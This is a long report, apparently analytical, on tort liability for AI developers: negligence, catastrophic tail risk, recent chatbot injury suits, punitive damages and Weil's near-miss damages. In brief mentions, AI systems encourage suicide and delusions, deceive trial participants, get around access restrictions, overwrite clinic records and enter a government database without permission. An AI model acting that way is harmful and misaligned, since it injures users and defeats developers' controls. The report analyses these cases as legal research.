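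Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that thorough documentation reduces the liability of responsible developers. They point out that following common practice is not always a defence. In 1932, a court found a tugboat owner negligent for not carrying a working radio receiver, even though most tugs did not have one. By the same reasoning, a court might find a developer negligent for not following voluntary standards for testing and risk management. Their evidence that documentation lowers liability comes partly from research on nuclear operators, conducted with judges, lawyers and insurers. This evidence is less applicable to AI developers, because nuclear operators are closely regulated and AI developers can more easily choose not to create a record.

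Developers do not always avoid creating evidence. Anthropic promises to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, and plans to keep logs of all critical work on AI development and search them for signs of trouble. Some of this would help a plaintiff. But the company decides what to leave out of its published reports, and Williams and Freund note that laws in California and the EU call for similar information. They also describe a reason not to look for danger that was unrelated to lawsuits. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

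Tests for ordinary harm are much more useful in court than tests for catastrophic risk. OpenAI's mental health tests bear directly on the Raine family's claim, whereas evidence that the same model could not help anyone build a biological weapon would do little for the company's defence. In the example above, testing would be worth doing if it reduced the developer's expected damages in ordinary suits by more than $5 million a year, but the developer could probably get most of that reduction from tests for everyday accidents. A bad result on a test for catastrophic risk could also hurt the developer in ordinary suits. If courts count that risk when judging breach, the clinic patient could use the result to show that the developer should have bought the monitor.

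## Do real lawsuits, juries and firms behave as the model assumes?

In the running example, every ordinary victim sues and recovers compensatory damages, and the developer cares only about those damages and the price of the monitor. Real developers may owe more or less than this in damages. By the start of December 2026, no jury appears to have reached a verdict in an AI injury suit, so much of the evidence on juries and firms comes from cars, drugs and mock trials.

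### AI injury suits in late 2026

*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) traces the current wave of suits to *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI, its two founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. A federal judge in Florida let most of her claims, including negligence, go ahead in May 2025. The parties later settled without disclosing the terms, so no court decided whether the company had been careless.

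Adam Raine's family sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits against the company and paused them until they had a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) says the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that families were still fighting OpenAI in San Francisco on December 1.

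Some of the victims never used the chatbot. Michigan Public (2026) describes seven suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The families accuse OpenAI of negligence for not reporting the shooter to the authorities after flagging her account. In another case, reported by Fortune (2025), a man killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her.

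Other claims concern injuries that people survived. A pastor alleges that bad medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). A suit against Google alleges that a version of its Gemini chatbot on school laptops coached a 13-year-old's suicide plot (Law360, *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*).

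These and similar reports describe about 30 private injury suits, by this reference's rough count. State governments have brought at least nine more. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists eight that state attorneys general filed on October 14, 2026, and Florida had sued in June.

The largest developers could easily pay for this many injuries. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put its annualised revenue at more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. If 30 plaintiffs each won $10 million, a hypothetical figure, the total would be $300 million, or about 1.5% of a year's revenue at that rate. The number of suits could grow a great deal, however.

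A smaller developer can be judgment-proof even for ordinary harm. Character.AI was worth more than $1 billion in 2023, when it had no revenue, and it entered bankruptcy in October 2026. The company cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", so the lawsuits may have contributed, but Harrison Dupré also describes serious trouble with revenue. Anyone who still has a claim against it must compete with its other creditors. Garcia had also sued Google, which had paid $2.7 billion in a deal that included hiring Character.AI's founders and dozens of its employees, but not every victim will have a second defendant with money.

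### Has anyone used catastrophic risk to show breach?

No reported ruling appears to have done so, and the injury suits give little reason to expect one soon. The plaintiffs mostly complain that companies failed to take inexpensive precautions. The Raine family alleges that OpenAI could already detect and stop dangerous conversations and used the same technology to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. If that is right, extending the technology to conversations about self-harm would have cost little. Reporting a flagged account to the police also costs little, although a company that reported too many people would harm some of them.

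These precautions resemble the $8 million monitor, which ordinary harm alone justifies. A plaintiff's lawyer gains nothing by raising the risk of catastrophe in such a case. Doing so might even help the defence, which could argue that the injury did not result from the risk that made the conduct careless. Lawyers would need to raise catastrophic risk to justify a precaution like the $25 million monitor, and nobody seems to have brought that case yet.

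In November 2026, advocacy groups filed a suit based on catastrophic risk, asking a judge to stop five companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). But the suit is not for negligence, so the judge could decide it without addressing due care.

The evidence from Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other groups could still help an ordinary plaintiff. They quote the companies' own warnings at length, including a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The clinic patient in the running example would have to show that a reasonable developer would have foreseen the catastrophe. A developer that has published such warnings would find it hard to deny this, though a general warning doesn't prove that a particular monitor would have reduced the risk.

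The states' cases come somewhat closer to negligence. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, but they also raise "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes. Iowa has a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Florida asks its court to find that OpenAI breached its duty of care to consumers, according to EPIC, a privacy organisation. However, the harms listed at the start of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) are ordinary ones, such as suicides, shootings and addiction among minors.

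### When nobody knows what care the court will require

Courts have issued so few rulings that a developer can only guess how they will judge its conduct. OpenAI, for example, argues that it had no duty to warn anyone before a shooting at Florida State University, because it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss another suit, brought by the estate of the man who killed Suzanne Adams. The dispute was about a parallel case in state court, so developers can't learn from the ruling what due care requires (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

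Even the choice of legal rule is unsettled. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey argue that courts should treat different AI harms differently, applying negligence to some and products liability, strict liability or new legislation to others.

Craswell and Calfee analysed the effect of such doubt in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). Let F(x) be the chance that a court finds an injurer negligent when it spends x on care, and let p(x)L be the expected harm. The injurer minimises

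x + F(x)p(x)L.

Spending more on care reduces this total in two ways. First, it makes an accident less likely, but the injurer undervalues that benefit because the injurer might have escaped liability for the accident anyway. Second, it makes a court less likely to find negligence, which saves the injurer money without protecting anyone. Craswell and Calfee found that injurers tend to take too much care when the doubt is slight, because the second effect is then stronger, and too little when the doubt is large.

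If damages leave out a catastrophe, L covers only ordinary harm, but F(x) can still reflect the tail risk. Suppose a developer that buys the $25 million monitor never loses in court. The chances of losing without it are invented for this report.

| How courts judge breach | Chance of losing without the monitor | D in the standard model | D with exact causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| They ignore the tail risk | 20% | $8 million | $2 million |
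| They count the tail risk | 90% | $36 million | $9 million |

Counting the tail risk makes the developer buy the monitor in the standard model, but not with exact causation, because damages can then never exceed $10 million.

The developer also has to guess whether a court will count the tail risk. In the standard model, it buys the monitor only if it expects to lose more than 62.5% of the time. To expect that, by this reference's calculation, it must believe that more than about 61% of courts would count the tail risk. That seems a lot to assume when no court has done so in an AI case.

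Doubt about the verdict can sometimes encourage precautions. Suppose the monitor costs $60 million, so the developer skips it with or without exact causation. If jurors saw strong protection of model weights as the mark of a careful company, it might cut the developer's chance of losing over the missing monitor from 90% to 75%. The developer would then pay up to $6 million a year for that protection in the standard model, or $1.5 million with exact causation, even if the protection never helped an ordinary victim. Strictly, protecting the weights does not excuse leaving out the monitor, so a well-instructed jury should not be swayed by that protection.

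### Juries and companies that put a price on lives

A developer that skips the $60 million monitor because the claims cost only $40 million takes a serious risk if a jury sees the calculation. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi tested how people react to such calculations. Nearly 500 people eligible for jury service read versions of a case in which a car's design had caused people to burn to death. In some versions, the company had compared the cost of a safer design with the value of the lives it would save and decided against the change.

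Participants were more willing to award punitive damages, and awarded more, when the company had done this analysis. Awards were larger when the company valued a life at the figure federal safety regulators use than when it used the lower sums courts typically award for a death. Viscusi suggested that jurors anchored on the company's figure and awarded more than that to make sure the company noticed.

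Participants responded individually to short written cases, with no trial or deliberation, so the exact sums may mean little. The direction of the results is more informative. Participants punished Viscusi's companies even though the companies had found that the safer design cost more than it was worth, which is a defence under the Hand formula. The AI developer's position would be worse, because by its own figures the monitor was worth almost twice its price to society. A developer careful enough to include a $1 trillion figure in its analysis might also have given the jury a very large anchor.

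The developer would buy the $60 million monitor only if punitive awards and other extra costs exceeded $20 million a year in the standard model, or $50 million with exact causation. The second figure is five times the compensatory damages, and constitutional limits on punitive awards could make that hard to sustain. The threat of punitive awards also works better against a company that writes down its reasoning than against one that never does the analysis.

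The best-known case is the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. In the popular account, Ford calculated that paying burn victims would be cheaper than fixing the tank. The evidence is a Ford memo that valued 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each. The total was about $49.5 million, compared with $137 million for a change costing $11 a vehicle.

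The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected much of this in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford had written the memo for federal regulators considering a new safety standard. It dealt with fuel leaks in rollovers and covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks from all American manufacturers. The $200,000 figure came from the regulators. The memo did not estimate what Ford would pay in lawsuits, and the jury in the main Pinto case never saw it. Schwartz pointed out that regulators had counted 27 deaths in Pinto fires after rear-end collisions, whereas the magazine article that made the case famous had claimed at least 500.

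So the Pinto is some evidence of what happens when a jury believes that a company compared B with D and chose to be careless, but poor evidence that companies actually do this. In 1978, jurors in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* heard that Ford had known of cheap ways to protect the fuel tank. They awarded Richard Grimshaw, who was 13 when he suffered severe burns, about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, so in total Ford owed him a little more than twice the compensation. A few months after the verdict, under pressure from regulators, Ford recalled about 1.5 million cars.

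The new suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting include an accusation of this type. The plaintiffs allege that public relations officials overrode the safety team's recommendation to refer the shooter's account to the authorities, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. If a jury believed the plaintiffs, the company could have to pay far more than the victims' losses.

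### Losing business after a lawsuit

Bad publicity could cost a large developer more than the damages awards do. Florida's attorney general put OpenAI's valuation at over $850 billion. A 1% fall in that valuation would cost its owners over $8.5 billion, about 28 times the $300 million in the earlier calculation.

How heavily markets punish a company depends on whom it has hurt. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 American firms that regulators had pursued for misstating their finances. On average, these firms lost more than 7.5 times as much through damaged reputation as through legal penalties. If the same multiple applied to the developer's $10 million in annual damages under exact causation, it would lose another $75 million a year through damaged reputation, for a total of $85 million, and would buy the $60 million monitor.

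But Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* that when companies broke environmental laws, their market value fell by roughly the amount of the legal penalties, leaving almost no loss to attribute to reputation. A common explanation is that investors stop trusting a firm that has deceived them, whereas a polluter's victims are usually strangers who would never have bought from it.

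Studies disagree about how much product recalls cost shareholders. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) concluded that drug and car recalls cost them far more than the direct expense of the recall. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls and found little effect on shareholders.

Chatbot companies have responded to injuries among their own users. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raine family sued. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November. Politicians and the press were also pressing both companies, so the lawsuits may not be the only cause. Still, these are changes a developer worried about ordinary claims would make, and they do nothing to reduce the risk that large numbers of AI agents misbehave at the same time.

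The victims of an AI catastrophe would mostly be strangers to the developer, like the victims of pollution. A developer that omits a precaution protecting only them may therefore lose few customers before a disaster. A near miss could change that if it made customers fear for their own systems. For example, a clinic might well switch to a competitor after an agent overwrote its records, even if no patient sued.

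### Why the bill may be smaller than the harm

Jurors may put some of the blame on people other than the developer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, gave 199 American participants two cases each from a set of four that included a fake kidnapping and a loss of data. When the participants divided the fault between the victim, the company that had deployed the AI system, the person using it and the system itself, 36% put some blame on the system. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again.

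Some of the system's blame moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where participants had blamed the system, depending on how the researchers measured it. If participants had simply treated companies as answerable for their systems, all of that blame would have moved to the company. The study did not ask participants to award damages, but shares of fault affect damages. In many states, a victim who is 20% at fault recovers 20% less, and some states make each defendant pay only its own share.

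Suppose juries put an average of 60% of the fault on the developer and it pays only that share. In the standard model, D falls from $40 million to $24 million, just below the monitor's $25 million price. The effect would be smaller where courts make any careless defendant pay the other defendants' shares too, a rule the researchers suggest applying to companies and users who handle generative AI without reasonable care. It might also be smaller for the clinic patient, who had no part in running the agent and is hard to blame.

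Most injured people probably never sue. Localio and colleagues (1991) compared New York hospital records with malpractice claims and found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligent care had made a claim. Families who lose a child after months of chatbot conversations can read the transcripts and find a lawyer, but a patient who receives the wrong dose may never learn that an AI agent changed the record. If only 2% of the developer's victims sued and won, D would be $800,000, and the developer would skip even the $8 million monitor.

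A developer that settles confidentially still pays, but its competitors and later victims don't learn how much. Three months after an unprecedented verdict in a similar case, YouTube reached a confidential settlement with a teenager who blamed social media for harming his mental health, according to CNA's *YouTube settles with teen averting new US addiction trial* (2026). A company has the most reason to settle when its internal documents would anger a jury, so the cases most like the Pinto case may be the least likely to reach a verdict. Each settlement also leaves the standard of care as uncertain as before.

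Delay also makes claims cheaper. The Raine family's suit was more than a year old in December 2026. If a developer can earn 10% a year on its money and pays $40 million in damages five years late without interest, the damages cost it about $24.8 million in today's money, again slightly less than the $25 million monitor. Some courts add interest, which reduces this advantage.

Competition makes precautions more expensive. Tech Justice Law, which represents several of the families, alleges that OpenAI rushed its GPT-4o model to market without meaningful safety testing. Florida blames the harms it lists on a drive to win an "AI arms race". These are opponents' allegations in court, but the incentive is real. If installing the $25 million monitor also lost the developer $20 million a year in business to faster competitors, its full cost would be $45 million, and the developer would rather pay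 $40 million in claims.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the model understates the cost to a firm of hurting its chatbot's users, at least when the victims are sympathetic and transcripts exist. Their families can prove much of what happened, jurors may be furious, and other customers notice. The model more likely overstates the cost of injuring people who never dealt with the firm's agent, because many of them will not know whom to sue. The running example is closer to the second situation.

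Almost none of this evidence concerns tail risks. Viscusi's participants and the Grimshaw jury were reacting to deaths that had already happened, and the reputation studies measured responses to misconduct that had become public. This evidence doesn't show how a jury would treat a company whose missing precaution had caused a modest injury and might have caused a disaster. A negligence suit by an organisation that stray AI agents had hacked would be a much better test. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other groups mention one possible case, in which an AI agent allegedly entered an Australian government healthcare database without permission, but it is not clear that anyone could prove a loss large enough to be worth suing over.

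## Can courts add the missing catastrophe to damages in smaller cases?

When injurers sometimes escape paying, courts can raise damages when they do pay, as with Shavell's polluter. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) turned this idea into a general rule. They argued that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Total damages should then equal the harm divided by the probability that the injurer has to pay for it.

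An AI catastrophe doesn't quite fit this rule, because the polluter escapes paying for more of the same waste, while the AI developer escapes paying for a different and much larger harm that has not happened. The same arithmetic still applies. With exact causation, a developer that skips the monitor pays for $10 million of the $110 million in expected harm that the monitor would prevent, so courts would have to multiply its damages by 11.

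The table gives this reference's calculation of the damages needed at each price.

| Yearly cost of the monitor | Total damages needed, as a multiple of the loss | Punitive damages per $1 of compensation |
|---|---|---|
| $8 million | 1 | None |
| $25 million | 2.5 | $1.50 |
| $60 million | 6 | $5 |
| Any justified price, up to $110 million | 11 | $10 |

If negligent developers instead paid for all $40 million of ordinary harm, as in the standard model, courts could use much smaller multiples. They would need to award 1.5 times the loss to get developers to pay for the $60 million monitor, and 2.75 times to get them to pay for every justified monitor.

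The right multiple of damages depends on the precaution. In the earlier comparison of two $8 million precautions, having a person confirm changes prevented $12 million of ordinary harm and $3 million of expected catastrophic harm, so the right multiple is 1.25. Protecting the model's weights prevented $1 million of ordinary harm and $60 million of expected catastrophic harm, which makes it 61. Suppose courts used 11 for both. A developer that could afford both precautions would buy both, since even protecting the weights would save it $11 million in damages. But a developer with only $8 million to spend would still choose to have a person confirm changes, because a flat multiplier doesn't change which precaution saves it more.

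No multiplier works if h is zero, because courts would have no award to multiply. This would happen if protecting the weights prevented no ordinary harm that anyone could trace.

Multiplying damages also multiplies the cost of mistaken verdicts. Suppose a developer buys the monitor, but courts wrongly find it careless one time in ten and charge it for the remaining $30 million of ordinary harm. Those mistakes cost it an average of $3 million a year with ordinary damages and $33 million with a multiplier of 11. The developer might respond by taking precautions that aren't worth their cost, or by withdrawing useful agents.

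### Weil's near-miss damages

Weil, who teaches at Touro Law, would set the extra damages case by case. The paper proposing this first appeared in January 2024. A later version, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, is due in the Oregon Law Review in 2027, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Weil explained the calculation in several shorter pieces in 2024.

A case qualifies for these punitive damages if the developer can pay for the harm and if precautions against that type of harm would normally also reduce the uninsurable risk. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil gives the example of a clinical trial run by a deceptive AI system. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so they receive $10 million in total compensation. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing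 $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the participants as punitive damages of $20 million each.

The calculation has to separate the harms a developer could pay for from those it couldn't, or the developer might pay twice for the same risk. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion, although the paper used a threshold of $1 trillion. Weil would start with a low threshold and let developers prove they could cover more. If a developer showed it could buy $100 billion of insurance, only the risk of larger disasters would count towards punitive damages.

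*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for one plaintiff's punitive award, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

N is the expected harm that would be too large to compensate. CP is this plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total expected compensation for everyone the developer's conduct injures. EP measures how much reducing this plaintiff's type of injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, EP is 1. If they cut the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure across all compensable injuries.

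To apply the formula to the missing monitor, let N be $100 million, the expected catastrophic harm that the monitor would prevent, and let CT be $10 million. (Weil defines N more broadly, as all the uninsurable risk from training or deploying the system.) Suppose half of the compensation is for injuries caused by agents that got around an access restriction, and the measure for these injuries is 1. The other half is for injuries caused by agents that strayed because a customer set up permissions badly, and the measure for these is 0.2. The average is then 0.6.

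If the agent that changed the clinic's record had got around a restriction, the patient would receive $400,000 in compensation and about $6.7 million in punitive damages. A patient with the same loss from badly set permissions would receive about $1.3 million in punitive damages. The punitive awards total $100 million, so the developer expects to pay $110 million in total and will buy any monitor worth its price.

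The weighting is meant to stop developers from removing the small incidents while leaving the large risk. Suppose a cheap measure cut the ordinary harm from $10 million to $1 million but did nothing about catastrophes. N would still be $100 million, and the remaining victims would share it, so the developer would save $9 million in compensation and nothing in punitive damages. Weil acknowledges that this fails if the developer prevents every compensable injury, because nobody is left to claim the $100 million. A developer that had almost eliminated small incidents would therefore have a very large incentive to eliminate the last few.

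CT in the formula is expected compensation, but Weil briefly suggests that a court could estimate it from the harm the system has actually done, since the company would probably withdraw the system after it failed. These two figures can be very different. If the clinical trial had only a 10% chance of going wrong in this way, a company facing a $2 billion award would expect to pay $200 million, a tenth of the risk it created. To make it expect to pay $2 billion, the court would have to award $20 billion. If the chance were 1%, the award would have to be $200 billion, more than Anthropic's $131 billion in cash. By this reference's calculation, the scheme starts to fail when near misses are merely rare, because the developer can't pay the award that would be needed.

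Estimating N is harder still. Weil suggests testing the model for particular routes to catastrophe. One set of tests would estimate the probability that the model could follow each route, and another the probability that it would if it could. Multiplying the two probabilities by the harm gives the expected harm from each route. The sum across routes is a minimum for N, because the tests may miss some routes.

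N should reflect what a reasonable developer would have believed when it trained or deployed the system. Weil's statements differ slightly on how much a court may infer from the near miss. In the article on the formula, Weil says the near miss can help experts choose which routes to examine but should not change the probabilities of those routes. In the AXRP interview, Weil allows a court to infer something from the failure about what the developer should have known, provided it doesn't infer too much. The second view seems more workable, since a jury that has heard how a system deceived a hundred patients would struggle to ignore it.

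### Malice and recklessness

American law would currently prevent most of these awards, because it reserves punitive damages for outrageous behaviour, as Diamond (1997) explains in *Integrating Punishment and Efficiency Concerns in Punitive Damages for Reckless Disregard*. Weil would remove the requirement to prove malice or recklessness, because he expects that most people injured by AI could not meet it.

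Many economists would agree. Calandrillo, in *Penalizing Punitive Damages* (2010), argues that the requirement has no economic justification. Courts should award punitive damages when an injurer can escape liability, even if the conduct offends nobody. If the injurer can't escape liability, offensive conduct alone is no reason to award them, because excessive damages raise prices and stop people from buying useful products. Calandrillo also defends punitive damages as a way to make up for losses that the law doesn't compensate. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, for example, maritime law excluded emotional distress and much of the fishing industry's economic loss. Calandrillo had contributed to a brief supporting the spill's victims. The argument resembles the one for AI near misses, except that the fishermen's losses had already happened.

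Some developers might meet the existing requirement for punitive damages. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that these may be justified if a company releases a model knowing of a highly significant risk that it will behave egregiously. A developer that refused to pay $60 million for the monitor when its own analysis valued it at $110 million would have a weak defense. But a 1 in 10,000 chance may not count as highly significant, however large the loss.

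In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), Weil concedes that no court has based punitive damages on a risk that never materialised. Courts also have no obvious way to relax the malice or recklessness requirement for AI alone, so a judge who wanted to help the clinic patient would have to change the rule for car accidents too. Weil therefore thinks legislation is the more likely route. A legislature could limit the change to AI and announce it before the first near miss, whereas courts have to wait for a case.

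### Constitutional limits

Legislation would still be subject to constitutional limits. States have broad discretion over punitive damages, but due process forbids "grossly excessive" punishment of civil defendants (Congressional Research Service, 2007). The Supreme Court has applied this principle to the size of an award, its ratio to compensation, and the people whose injuries a jury may consider.

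The most helpful precedent for Weil is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). An oil company, TXO, had agreed to pay Alliance royalties for the right to drill on land in West Virginia. It then bought a worthless deed for $6,000, claimed that Alliance might not own the rights, and went to court to force down the royalties. The scheme failed, and Alliance lost only the $19,000 it spent defending its title. But a jury awarded it another $10 million in punitive damages, more than 500 times as much, and the Court let the award stand. The lead opinion relied partly on the millions of dollars potentially at stake, so a court can consider harm that a defendant might have done but didn't.

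However, TXO acted in bad faith as part of a wider pattern of fraud, and its scheme threatened the same company that sued it. Neither is likely to be true of an AI developer that carelessly left out a monitor.

Later decisions were stricter. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a case about a repainted car, the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compared with the actual and potential harm to the plaintiff, and what penalties the law provided for similar conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court rejected punitive damages of 145 times the compensation and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process. It allowed for higher ratios where a particularly egregious act had caused only a small economic loss. But where compensation is already large, punitive damages may be limited to the same amount, according to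 FindLaw's *U.S. Supreme Court Issues Opinion Clarifying the Scope of Punitive Damages*.

Calandrillo calls the resulting ceiling of about ten to one arbitrary, and economically it is, because the harm a defendant escapes paying for can be any multiple of the harm it pays for. The Court denied that it was setting a formula, but Calandrillo cites research suggesting that lower courts often treat the ceiling as one.

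In the running example, the developer's choice of monitors depends heavily on which ratio applies. At 9 to 1, total damages could reach $100 million, so the developer would skip only monitors that cost between $100 million and $110 million. At 1 to 1, total damages could reach only $20 million, and the developer would not even buy the $25 million monitor. Either ratio might apply, because the patient's $400,000 might count as a large award or a small one. Weil's own example far exceeds both ratios, because adding $2 billion to $10 million is a ratio of 200 to 1.

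The limits also weaken Weil's protection against developers that only suppress small incidents. When the developer cut ordinary harm to $1 million, the formula kept punitive damages at $100 million by raising the ratio to 100 to 1. If courts capped the ratio at 9 to 1, punitive damages would fall to $9 million, and the cheap measure would save the developer far more than it should.

A state legislature could make large punitive awards easier to defend under *BMW v. Gore* by setting a large civil penalty for leaving out safeguards against catastrophe, because judges could then cite it as a comparable penalty. That is this reference's inference, and no court has tested it.

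### Harm to people outside the lawsuit

The greatest constitutional difficulty comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007). Jesse Williams died from smoking, and his widow sued the company that made his cigarettes for deceiving him about the danger. The jury awarded about $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages, after her lawyer had asked it to think about how many other smokers in Oregon had died. By five votes to four, the Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit. It reasoned that the company could not defend itself against claims by absent smokers, for example by showing that some of them had known the risks. The jury would also "be left to speculate" about how many victims there were and how badly they were hurt.

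A court would have to speculate even more about an AI catastrophe, since there would be no victims yet. The Court also said that the potential harm it had considered in earlier cases was harm to the plaintiff. The clinic patient could therefore claim very little for the risk of catastrophe. If a $1 trillion loss fell evenly on 340 million people, each would lose about $3,000, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of that loss has an expected cost of about 30 cents.

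Weil's supporters could reply that near-miss damages charge a company for taking a risk rather than punish it for injuring strangers. Most judges would probably see little difference, because the damages would still be for the danger to strangers.

The ruling does let a jury consider the danger to the public when it decides how reprehensible the conduct was. The patient's lawyers could therefore use the tail risk to show that the developer was reckless, and then ask for punitive damages within the usual ratio. The jury could not calculate the award from N, but an award within that ratio might be enough. Suppose courts awarded punitive damages of nine times compensation whenever they found recklessness. By this reference's calculation, the developer would buy the $25 million monitor if it expected that finding in one sixth of its cases, and the $60 million monitor if it expected it in five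 ninths. This seems to be the most realistic way for courts to use punitive damages against tail risk without new law, though it works only against developers that knew about the risk.

### Trout's objections

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, makes four objections to Weil's proposal. One is that it is so new that it might violate due process and would require a major change across all of tort law. Weil had already answered part of this objection by arguing that punitive damages are meant to deter when compensation alone deters too little, and that state courts can adapt them. This answers the objection about tort law but not the one about due process, because state courts cannot override the Constitution.

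Trout also doubts that courts could find enough ordinary injuries that are correlated with uninsurable risks. Weil sees no strong reason to expect near misses to be unlikely, but again concedes, in *The limits of liability* (2024), that the mechanism would not work for risks that give no warning. In an online discussion, Weil added that the scheme won't deter companies whose decision-makers believe near misses will be rare, even if they are wrong. Weil was also unsure whether any politically feasible policy would do much about risks that give no warning.

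Another objection is that the estimates will be unreliable. Trout expects courts to estimate correlations ad hoc, with widely varying results, and without using all the available information. Weil makes two points in reply to other critics that also apply here. First, any policy for reducing AI risk, including regulation, relies on some estimate of the risk, and a jury at least has the advantage of having seen the system fail. Second, the estimates don't have to be precise, because developers will still expect to pay about the right amount if juries are as likely to overestimate as to underestimate.

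That second reply assumes that developers would pay high awards in full. Suppose juries were equally likely to award punitive damages of 2 or 18 times compensation. The average is 10, which is correct for the monitor. If judges cut the higher awards to 9 times compensation, the average falls to 5.5, and expected total damages fall from $110 million to $65 million. A developer that went bankrupt before it could pay the highest awards would also pay less on average. Noisy estimates therefore make damages too low on average, even if juries are unbiased.

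Trout's last objection is that near-miss damages would give developers a very indirect signal about what to fix, and that developers might find good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety measures. Multiplying damages does make lawyers more valuable. A legal team that reduced the chance of losing from certainty to 75% would save the developer $2.5 million a year with ordinary damages and $27.5 million with damages of 11 times the loss. But the monitor also becomes more valuable, so the developer would still buy it for $60 million unless its lawyers could reduce the chance of losing to below about 55%. Trout's objection seems stronger for precautions whose effect on the award is hard to predict. A developer can't easily work out how much a new safety technique would reduce a future jury's estimate of N, whereas it can check whether it has a monitor.

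The size of the awards creates a problem that Trout doesn't mention. A participant in the clinical trial who lost $100,000 would receive $20.1 million. Such sums would attract skilled lawyers to near misses, which might be useful, but they would also attract weak and invented claims. Weil's original paper considers legislation that would send part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. But if the plaintiffs' share were too small, they would have little reason to pay for expensive evidence about catastrophic risk.

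### Correcting compensation or adding punishment

Porat would correct the shortfall in compensatory damages, whereas Geistfeld relies on punitive damages for breaches in bad faith. Porat's approach has clear advantages when someone has suffered the missing loss. If courts undervalue a victim's emotional harm or lost years, they can award more without having to find bad faith. But the clinic patient's $400,000 already covers the patient's whole loss. Correcting how courts treat causation could at most make the developer pay for all $40 million of ordinary harm, which would justify buying a $25 million monitor but not a $60 million one. Compensatory damages can't also cover the catastrophe, because nobody has suffered it.

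Geistfeld's approach fits the $60 million monitor better. A developer that knows the law requires the monitor but decides that paying claims is cheaper has chosen to breach its duty. Punitive damages for that choice need not depend on the size of the catastrophe. To remove the developer's saving, a court would have to add $50 million a year to the $10 million in compensation, or $15 million for the $25 million monitor. Adding slightly more would make due care cheaper. Polinsky and Shavell mention a similar reason for punitive damages, to take away the illicit gains people make from malicious acts.

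This has a practical advantage over Weil's formula because the court does not have to estimate N. To find breach, it must decide only that the monitor's benefits exceeded its cost. It can then base the award on that cost, which is in the developer's accounts. For the $60 million monitor, the ratio would be 5 to 1, within the constitutional limit, and the court would be punishing the developer for its own decision rather than for injuries to strangers to the lawsuit. But if only half of the victims sued, the court would have to double the total, and a developer that had honestly misjudged the risk would not be in bad faith. The approach also still requires at least one injured plaintiff.

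### Charging for risk before anyone is hurt

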